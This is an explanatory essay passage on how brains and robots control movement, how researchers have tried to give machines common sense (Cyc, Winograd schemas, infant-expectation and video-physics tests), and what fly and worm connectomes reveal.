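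People have little control over this learning. Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer (2006) rotated a cursor's movement 45 degrees away from the hand's, and told people to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring target 45 degrees the other way. This worked at once, but over the following trials their reaches drifted off target. The brain kept correcting the mismatch between where the hand aimed and where the cursor went, even though this made the reaches less accurate. When Jordan Taylor and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 with patients whose cerebellum had degenerated, the patients hardly drifted, and so did better than healthy people.

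Researchers disagree about whether such learning updates the forward model or adjusts the commands directly. Alkis Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Adrian Haith argued in 2021 that it adjusts the commands. When they showed people their movements reversed as in a mirror, the unconscious corrections went the wrong way and made the errors grow, which an updated forward model should have prevented. Miall's result still supports prediction because it does not depend on learning, but adaptation is now weaker evidence for it.

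### The cerebellum

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, which makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. Nearly all of them are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each. They feed much larger Purkinje cells, each of which receives well over 100,000 inputs. In 1969 David Marr proposed that this circuit learns. In his account, the granule cells recode the situation in great detail, and a separate fibre to each Purkinje cell signals when to change its connections from the granule cells. James Albus suggested soon afterwards that the fibre signals an error and weakens the connections that were active at the time. Later recordings largely supported Albus's proposal, though the full account is more complicated.

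People with a damaged cerebellum can still move, but they overshoot, and as the hand nears a target it swings from side to side, much like the simple controller with the old picture. The neurologist Gordon Holmes studied soldiers with gunshot wounds, and one patient told him that he could move his left arm without thinking but had to think out every movement of his right. Doctors in China have described a woman who was born without a cerebellum and learned to walk, though late and unsteadily. The cerebellum seems to make movement quick and smooth.

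The cerebellum's 69 billion neurons should not all be counted as working on movement, because large parts of the cerebellum exchange signals with areas of the cortex that deal with language and planning. But the count should also include neurons outside the cerebellum, since the motor cortex, the basal ganglia and the spinal cord all work on movement too.

### Touch

Once the fingers touch the cup, sight is of limited use, because the fingers hide the surfaces they are touching and friction is invisible. About 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres serve the palm and fingers of each hand, most densely at the fingertips. Different fibres respond to steady pressure, stretched skin, vibration, and the tiny slips that come before an object falls. When the cup starts to slip, the grip tightens in less than a tenth of a second, usually before the person notices.

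Roland Johansson, the Swedish physiologist who worked out much of this, filmed a volunteer taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took about seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the volunteer fumbled several times and took roughly four times as long, despite still being able to see and having muscles that worked as before.

### How robots learned to walk

Robots have the same difficulties, except that their designers can choose the joints. Ten years ago, humanoid robots mostly fell over. Engineers calculated each movement from equations for a simplified body, for instance by treating the leg as an upside-down pendulum. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), they now train a neural network to control the whole body at once instead of using the pendulum model.

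Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning in simulation. The network receives the robot's joint angles and tilt and sends commands to the joints. At first the commands are nearly random and the simulated robot collapses. The network scores higher for moving as asked and lower for falling, and training adjusts its parameters to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. Thousands of copies can practise at once, far faster than real time. The engineers also vary the robot's weight, the friction of the floor and the delay in its sensors from run to run, so that the network learns to handle a range of conditions that includes the real robot's.

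New motors also mattered. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning before, but a robot with conventional motors broke whenever the network made a mistake. His motors give way when hit, and the current they draw is a fair measure of the force they exert. Still, neither Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics nor Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, would say yes when the magazine asked whether their humanoids could handle any staircase or door.

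### From a sentence to a movement

Handling objects needs another kind of training, because it is hard to simulate a crumpled shirt and even harder to write a scoring rule for every chore. Most robots now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It starts as a multimodal language model trained on pictures and text from the internet. People then guide a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training adjusts the model until it produces the operator's movements when given the images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".

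The first of these models, RT-2, output movements in the same way as words. It described each step with seven numbers: three for how far to shift the gripper, three for how far to turn it and one for how far to open it. Each number could take 256 values, so if the range for a shift was 10 centimetres, the finest step was about 0.4 millimetres. The robot moved, the camera took another picture, and the model produced seven more numbers. Newer models output a short sequence of movements at a time, which makes the motion smoother. Many humanoids also use two models, one to plan the steps and a VLA model to turn each step into commands, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes.

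None of the seven numbers is a force. Video does not record force either, and an operator using a hand controller often can't feel what the robot touches. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed to control force intelligently. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, agreed that VLA models basically learn to move from pose to pose. An ordinary egg and a steel one can look the same but need very different handling.

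More camera recordings cannot supply information that cameras don't capture, and even these recordings are scarce. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024) reports that there is no equivalent of the internet for robot movements. It also describes an example from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, in which a robot pushes a bottle across a table in exactly the same way each time, but the bottle stops in different places because of bumps in the surface too small to see.

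Robots can partly avoid the problem by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared this to moving a chair with a car, where a driver going very slowly only has to think about position. Slowing down also worked for the controller with the old picture, but in both cases the movement takes longer.

### What robots could do at the start of 2026

The most careful survey is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It graded the best robot available on each of 14 tasks, counting only robots that worked without human control.

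| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
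| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things under water |

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling objects. A robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Warehouses are an exception, where Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain say reliability in such warehouses is above 99%. But the task is simple, and Amazon can arrange the building to suit the robot.

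Most robots in the survey took 3 to 10 times as long as a person, and about 20 times as long with an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain think speed matters less than whether a skill transfers to new objects or surroundings, since a slow robot can still work 20 hours a day, or fold laundry while its owner is out. Few demonstrations tested transfer. The best of those came from Physical Intelligence, whose robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms they had not seen before, after training on data from about 104 homes.

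Results on ordinary test rigs could be much worse. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), an April presentation, reports a comparison of four freely available VLA models at picking up and putting down objects. The best model had 5% of human throughput and needed a person's help about every four minutes.

### The autumn results

On November 10 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets out of bins and set them on trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, as Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports. These were working production lines, so the result is better evidence than a laboratory video. It still falls short of warehouse standards, which allow fewer than ten failures per thousand. If the 96% rate applies to single parts,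 Apollo 2 fails 40 times per thousand. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, and Parada said that developers have to choose between accuracy at a few tasks and competence at many.

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for the previous model, from July. Using five-fingered hands, Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a trash bag. People find the start of a screw thread largely by feel. DeepMind says the new model's success rates are 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task, which would raise the rate for screwing in a bulb to between 47% and 72%.

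General-purpose language models with no special training for robots can now also control them. In a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released on November 25, nine models wrote programs to direct a simulated humanoid, while separate software kept it balanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Every model that got a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms.

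A test published three days later, *Robots' Last Exam*, separated planning a job from controlling a body. It sets whole jobs in simulation, such as making a drink in a café. When the models could steer grippers that floated freely in the air, Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of 16 jobs, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026). When they had to work through a robot's two arms, which can bend only in limited ways, none of the nine models finished any. Planning the jobs was already hard, and Bernstein's problem kept the models from finishing even those they could do with floating grippers.

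These models are also slow. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* found in October that GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. Laurente-Ticong also describes a later experiment with real robot arms, in which better control software cut the time Astra needed to stand three bottles upright from about 17 minutes to 4. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* nevertheless reports that a Stanford and Caltech system used Astra to fetch medicine from a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, without any training data from that kitchen. The system was tested on only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, but this kind of transfer was rare in February.

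### Would more data be enough?

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the humanoid robot industry is collecting the wrong data. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued that humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. Learning from raw data worked for speech and pictures, he wrote, partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture sound and images. Nobody has done the same for touch, and most companies train on video and ignore the thousands of receptors in a hand. He has called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. He expects there to be many robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but he doesn't expect them to look like people.

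The best evidence against him comes from a challenge the roboticist Benjie Holson set in 2025. Holson chose household tasks he thought robots with cameras and simple grippers couldn't do, including turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence did many of them within months, without force sensing. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do, and that more demonstrations apparently made up for the missing sense. Physical Intelligence's model, which had already been trained on other robot tasks, succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model without that earlier training never succeeded, even with the same practice on each task.

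So touch is not always necessary for a precise task. But the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person, and nobody showed it opening a different lock. Brooks was writing about dexterity in general, whereas this was a fixed task done slowly, where vision has the best chance of replacing touch.

Russ Tedrake, also at MIT, expects large-scale data collection and large pretrained models to do for robots what they did for chatbots. The kind of data seems to matter as much as the amount. LiberAI (2026), a robotics company, found that 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves that track the hand were better training data than 2 million hours of web video. Its model succeeded in 36% of attempts at 60 tasks for which it had seen no robot demonstrations, but only 10.5% on the hardest third. The gloves measured position, not force. Some developers have begun to add touch. The training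 of Gemini Robotics 2.5 drew on 5,000 hours of handling recorded with touch sensors, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). If touch data turns out to be what robots needed, Brooks will have been right about the cause of the problem but wrong about how long it would last. Frank Park, who wrote a standard textbook on robotics, told Quanta Magazine that the VLA design is "just all wrong", because its foundations leave out force and acceleration.

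Tedrake's strongest argument is that today's robots are extremely capable when a person operates them remotely, so anyone who blames the hardware is making excuses. Tesla's humanoids, for example, could mix drinks at a 2024 event because employees were controlling them from nearby. Operators usually have to rely on sight, as the robot's own software does, so their success also suggests that a robot can do useful work without touch.

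But the operator has experience with touch that the software lacks. Someone who has handled cups for decades can see that one is full and expect it to be heavy, and a forward model trained by touch keeps working for a while after touch is lost. Johansson's volunteer did eventually light the match. Remote operation therefore shows that existing robots could do much more with better control, but it doesn't show that video alone can teach that control. Hardware still matters too, because operators can only demonstrate what their robot is able to do. In the Stanford kitchen, the motors in the robot's fingers overheated when they worked for long.

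## What is common sense, and why could nobody write it down?

A robot operator's expectation that a full cup will be heavy is a piece of common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that adults assume everyone shares. People rarely state it, so the easiest way to notice it is to look at what a simple story leaves out:

*Mary filled the kettle with water. When it whistled, she poured the water into her cup.*

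In *CYC* (1995), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a version of this story to show how much a translator has to know. Japanese has separate words for cold and hot water, so the translator must realise that the water was cold in the first sentence and hot in the second, though neither sentence mentions temperature.

A reader understands the passage by filling in what it leaves out. Someone put the kettle on a stove, the water boiled and the steam made the whistle, so "it" must be the kettle and not the water. The water in the cup came from the kettle, which is now lighter. The cup was upright. Mary was close enough to hear the whistle and knew what it meant. She held the kettle by the handle because the rest would have burned her. She probably wants tea, and she will let it cool before she drinks.

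Almost all of these facts have exceptions. Mary might, for example, be using the cup to fill a hot-water bottle. The facts are also too obvious to print. Lenat's example is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. No encyclopedia contains this, and telling it to another adult would probably confuse or insult them.

### Stating what stays the same

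Researchers who tried to write common sense down mostly used formal logic, in which a program derives new statements from those it already has. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out an awkward consequence. They had to tell the program what each action changes, and also everything it leaves alone. This is the frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates with two rules:

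- After you paint a thing a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After you move a thing to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a red chair is in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can derive that the chair is in the garden. It can't derive that the chair is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour. Two more rules would fix this, one that moving a thing doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But with 100 actions and 500 properties, if each action changes five properties, the program needs 100 × 495 = 49,500 such rules.

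A single rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them would be much shorter. But in ordinary logic, a new premise can never cancel a conclusion. If a program has concluded that the chair is still blue after the move, it can't withdraw that conclusion when it learns that someone moved the chair into a vat of white paint. Researchers therefore built logics that allow exceptions, but these created a new problem. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. A program that assumed as few changes as possible found two equally good versions of events. In one, Fred dies; in the other, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he lives. Later logics avoid this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved.

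Philosophers saw a wider problem behind it. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the cup's location changes and the teapot's doesn't, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. If the robot updates only the facts about the cup, it will look for the spoon in the cupboard, but if it checks every fact it has stored after every movement, it will never finish making the tea. It needs to check the relevant facts, and which ones are relevant depends on the job. The cup can now be filled, which matters if the robot is making tea, and the shelf is now bare, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the job would need further rules about which features of the job matter, and so on without end.

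McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, so a robot doesn't have to be perfect. This is fair, but as the philosopher Jerry Fodor answered, an engineer still wouldn't know where the robot should stop checking. Both sides were arguing about machines that store their knowledge as sentences, and the largest of these was Lenat's.

### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because he thought a program could learn only things close to what it already knew. He planned for his team to enter about a million everyday facts by hand, and for Cyc to collect the rest by reading from the mid-1990s on.

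The staff found the facts by looking for places where a writer had relied on the reader to know something unstated. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the wet head is the horse's, so Cyc had to include the facts that horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would then make the fact as general as possible (animals have heads) and add related facts (an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it). The staff treated each statement as true by default and within a stated context, because such facts can have exceptions. People can usually see each other's noses, for example, but not in the dark.

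Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, showed how Cyc used such statements. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc needed six facts:

1. People love their children.
2. A daughter is one of a person's children.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
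6. Happy people smile.

The program assumed that the parent was not smiling and combined the facts until it reached a contradiction. The chain of steps also served as an explanation, which was Cyc's great strength.

General rules saved Cyc's staff a lot of typing. They would have needed on the order of 100 million statements to record that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most familiar kinds of living thing. Instead, they entered the biologists' classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

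Reasoning with the rules turned out to be the harder part. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was so slow that more than a million queries in a row ran out of time, and around 2013 the team quietly switched it off. By then Cyc relied on special-purpose reasoners, and it eventually had more than 1,100 of them. When a new application ran too slowly, the team showed human experts the steps Cyc was taking, asked how they avoided those steps, and programmed another shortcut. Cyc's facts could be general, but finding the relevant ones quickly required a separate solution for each kind of problem, much as the critics of sentence-based machines had feared.

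Cyc never learned to read well enough to take over from its staff. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that it took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach about 30 million assertions, and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting did not come. Cyc did find commercial uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped to find patients for clinical studies, but only after developers had added more knowledge for the purpose, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, is kinder than Liu. His obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* argues that somebody still has to do what Lenat attempted, though it doesn't suggest that Cyc could replace language models.

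Besides speed, Cyc faced Polanyi's paradox. Lenat and Marcus themselves doubted that English could express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

### What babies expect

Babies seem to know a few things about objects and people before they can speak. Jean Piaget, who founded the study of children's thinking, noticed that babies younger than about eight months didn't search for a toy after he covered it with a cloth. He concluded that they did not yet know it still existed. Later researchers suspected that the babies knew but couldn't organise a search, so they instead measured how long babies looked at events, assuming that babies look longer at events that violate their expectations.

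In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the other it swung all the way over, as if the box were gone. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with that movement.

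Other expectations appear later. In a 1992 study by Baillargeon and colleagues, babies watched a hand push a box along a platform until only 15% of its base rested on the platform, yet the box did not fall. Babies of six and a half months looked longer at this than at a well-supported box, but those of five and a half months did not, which suggests that babies learn from experience how much support a box needs.

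In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested what babies expect of people. Nine-month-olds repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys, and then she swapped the toys' positions. The babies looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one. They seemed to expect the person to want the same toy. They showed no such pattern when a rod replaced the hand. Five-month-olds who watched the hand showed a weaker version of the pattern.

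Looking is an ambiguous measure, and critics have offered simpler explanations. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that babies of five and a half months looked longer at the full swing of the screen even when nothing stood in its way, perhaps because it moves more. This conflicts with the original study, in which babies showed no preference when there was no obstacle. Babies' later behavior is harder to explain so simply. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson let 11-month-olds handle a toy that had just appeared to pass through a wall or hang in mid-air. The babies tended to bang the toy if they had seen it go through the wall and to drop it if they had seen it float.

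More ambitious claims about babies have been harder to replicate. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that six- and ten-month-olds preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported that when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment, 49% of the babies chose the helper. In another 2007 study, Victoria Southgate and colleagues found that two-year-olds looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed a ball to be. A 2021 attempt to repeat this in two laboratories, by a team that included Southgate, failed. The evidence is therefore much better for an early understanding of objects and simple goals than of morals or mistaken beliefs.

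### Knowledge from predicting words

Language models acquired a great deal of common sense without anyone entering it. In training, the model reads a stretch of text, gives every possible next word a probability and pays a penalty that depends on the probability p it gave to the word that actually came next:

penalty = −log₂ p

In the text "The kettle whistled, so Mary poured the boiling", the next word is "water". A model that gave "water" a probability of 1% receives a penalty of 6.6 bits, while one that gave it 90% receives 0.15. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this penalty over far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Learning word pairs such as "boiling water" helps at first. Lowering the penalty further requires predictions that depend on what is happening in the story, such as who has the cup and whether the kettle is empty.

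Learning to predict text gets around the problem that writers rarely state the obvious. Hardly any book says that people have to be awake to eat, which is one of the facts Lenat's team typed in. But people in stories wake up before breakfast and stop eating when they doze off, so a model that has picked up the pattern predicts the text better. Nobody has to write rules for finding the relevant facts either, because training also shapes which parts of the text affect a prediction. But no one can read or check the model's knowledge as they could with Cyc.

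Lenat had considered and rejected this route. He wrote in 1995 that statistics and word frequencies could not determine whom "they" refers to when police arrest demonstrators because "they feared violence".

### The Winograd schemas

Researchers later turned that kind of sentence into a test. Terry Winograd, who wrote the block-stacking program of around 1970, had used in his thesis the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and a second version with "advocated" in place of "feared". In the first, "they" refers to the councilmen, and in the second, to the demonstrators. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, or too small.

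*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the test's design and how programs did on it. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as picking the nearest noun would be right half the time. The designers also excluded pairs that word associations could solve. For example, they rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019, a language model trained on text and then on similar pronoun questions got 72.5% right, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

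Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the test, don't think the systems that beat it showed common sense. The test covered a single kind of question, and Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that people would devise clever tricks that worked only on that kind. Another researcher predicted that a smart graduate student would crack it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. People could also write only about three good schemas an hour, and nobody could say exactly when word associations were enough to solve one. But the result did refute Lenat's narrower claim, because the systems resolved the pronouns using statistics learned from text.

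### Impossible events on video

Tests of everyday physics for machines use the same method as tests with babies. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic videos in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either goes straight or changes course. Going straight is possible only on the clear path and changing course only on the blocked one, so a model can't succeed by judging the ball's movement alone. Other sets test models on the principles that hidden objects persist, keep their shape and move without jumps.

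People judged 96.4% of the main videos correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. An earlier V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the first IntPhys test, which used much simpler scenes.

Results from 2026 are only slightly better. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), simple classifiers trained to spot the impossible videos from video models' internal activity scored roughly 55% to 68%. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports about 58% for V-JEPA 2 with the same method.

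V-JEPA 2 predicts how a video will continue, and researchers often treat a large prediction error as the equivalent of a baby's long look. Hristov and colleagues tested this with a ball that fell towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. A ball can't stop in mid-air over a hole or fall through a solid platform, but the model's error was higher for stopping in both cases. The error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether that movement was possible. *LeWorldModel* (2026) had reported that its model's error rose whenever an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but Hristov and colleagues found that changing an object's colour also raised the same model's error.

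The extra error can also be in the wrong place. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a model on video from cameras worn by young children. In one early version, the total error was higher for the impossible video in 66 of 150 pairs, but in 19 of those the error was lower at the spot where the impossible thing happened.

Other programs, called video world models, generate a video from a single picture. Their developers hope that robots will practise inside them. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu et al., 2026) gave 11 of these programs 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, one picture might show a box just short of the point where it would tip off a table, and the other a box just past it. To solve a pair, a program had to get both outcomes right, so guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The best program solved 18.3%. The programs did worse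 than chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, which had to be wrong for one of them.

When Luo and colleagues told the best program what would happen, it drew the right outcomes for 73.7% of pairs, so it could mostly depict the outcomes but not predict which one would happen. Gemini 4 Argon, a multimodal model that answered in words, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs, against 31.3% for the best video generator. When it could write programs to measure the picture, it solved 93.3%. It made three mistakes on 480 simulated pictures, many of which were very close to the tipping point. Adding a physics simulator barely changed its answers.

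### Trick questions and other minds

Written trick questions are harder for models than they look because they are worded like familiar exercises. SimpleBench, a 2024 collection of such questions, includes a word problem about how many ice cubes someone drops into a frying pan each minute. The cubes are melting, so the arithmetic is irrelevant. On the full set, nine people averaged 83.7%, while the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%.

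Tests of reasoning about other people have a similar history. In the standard version, someone reads the label on a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside. Children usually pass such tests at about four. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person expected chocolate. A year later James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as the people at understanding false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising tactless remarks.

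*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of language models with people. It ran 258 psychology experiments, on other minds, blame, causes and everyday physics, on 50 models released up to April 2026. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so it measured how well a model's average answers tracked people's, using R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

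| Material | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, though a low match score doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

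### A missing model or missing examples?

Researchers disagree about what the remaining errors mean. Marcus thinks they show that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal record of the current situation and a way to predict what will happen next. In 2023 he and Lenat described an exchange about *Romeo and Juliet* in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem in multimodal models, which relied more on facts learned in training than on the video when they estimated physical quantities. Such a model may do well with ordinary scenes but make mistakes when something has an unusual size.

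On the other view, the errors come from gaps in the training data, and those gaps are shrinking. Results on the Winograd schemas and SimpleBench fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues also found that larger models matched people better on text, images and video, though progress was much slower than in mathematics or programming. If this view is right, training on suitable examples should fix the remaining errors. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) provides such examples for video models in a large set of three-dimensional scenes based on psychologists' experiments.

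For video generators, the first view currently has better evidence. They fail even on common scenes, such as a cup near the edge of a table. Making them larger and training them on physics barely helps. Successive models in the Cosmos family solved 10.3%, 10.7% and 13.7% of Luo and colleagues' pairs. The case against multimodal language models is weaker. To measure a picture usefully, Gemini 4 Argon had to use the fact that the box's overhang determines whether it falls, so its mistakes when it didn't measure probably came from misjudging distances.

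Training a model on one kind of case and testing it on another would distinguish between the two views better than another overall score. Developers could train a video model to recognize that objects still exist behind screens, then test it on objects carried away in a closed box. If it improves only on screens, every new way of hiding an object will need its own training examples. If it also keeps track of the object in the box, it may have lacked only more varied data.

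Researchers can also look inside the network for a record of where the hidden object is. Finding one would not show that the model uses it to make predictions, because Hristov and colleagues could read some physical information out of V-JEPA 2 even though its prediction errors did not reliably reflect it. To test this, researchers would have to change the record to place the object on the left instead of the right, and see whether the model then predicts that the object will come out on the left.

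## Can the brain's method be read off its wiring?

Anyone who has an artificial network's files can look up the strength of every connection, change one and see what happens. To get anything similar from a brain, neuroscientists have to kill the animal and cut its brain into thousands of slices. From the slices they build a connectome, a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. They have done this for a worm and several fruit flies, so they can now check how much of an animal's behavior follows from its wiring.

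### Making the map

A fruit fly's brain is smaller than a poppy seed. In 2013, Davi Bock and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia began to map the brain of a female fly (New York Times, 2024). They hardened it with chemicals, shaved it into 7,050 sections and took about 21 million pictures of them. A light microscope cannot separate the thinnest fibres, so this kind of mapping requires an electron microscope and sections only tens of nanometres thick.

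Software then traces each neuron by matching its outline in one picture with its outline in the next, building up the cell's shape in three dimensions. Even if each match were right 99.9% of the time, a fibre that crosses 1,000 sections would be traced without error only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A missed match splits a neuron in two and a false match joins two neurons together, so people have to proofread the result. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers did this for the fly, according to Troitsky Variant's *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"). Another program predicted from the pictures which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, each synapse releases. The map came out in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

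### What the map leaves out

The pictures show where two neurons touch, but not how strongly a spike in one affects the other. Most modellers use the number of synapses between the two cells as a substitute. Even whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other can be unclear. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, describe a worm neuron that has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour through one chemical but excites it through another. The fly pictures also don't show gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells.

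Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor, whether or not a synapse connects the two. These chemicals, which include dopamine and a large family of small proteins called neuropeptides, can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Eve Marder showed this in lobsters, where the small group of neurons that moves the stomach produces different rhythms depending on the chemicals around it. Such chemicals are also part of the reason a fly responds differently to the same smell when it is hungry or sleepy.

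Finally, a connectome records one animal's wiring at one moment. Some of the synapses are there because of what the animal learned, but the map doesn't show how experience strengthens or weakens them. A model built from the map alone therefore can't learn anything new.

### Forty years with the worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual adult form has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues in Cambridge published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the job, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed pictures. They combined sections from several worms and found about 5,000 synapses between neurons and 600 gap junctions.

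Even with a complete map of such a small nervous system, building a working model has been hard. In 2011 a group of volunteers started OpenWorm to build one. Their simulated worm can crawl, but it can't find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. For years, signals in the model went only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to its own movements. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, added feedback from the body to the neurons and reproduced a realistic zigzag crawl.

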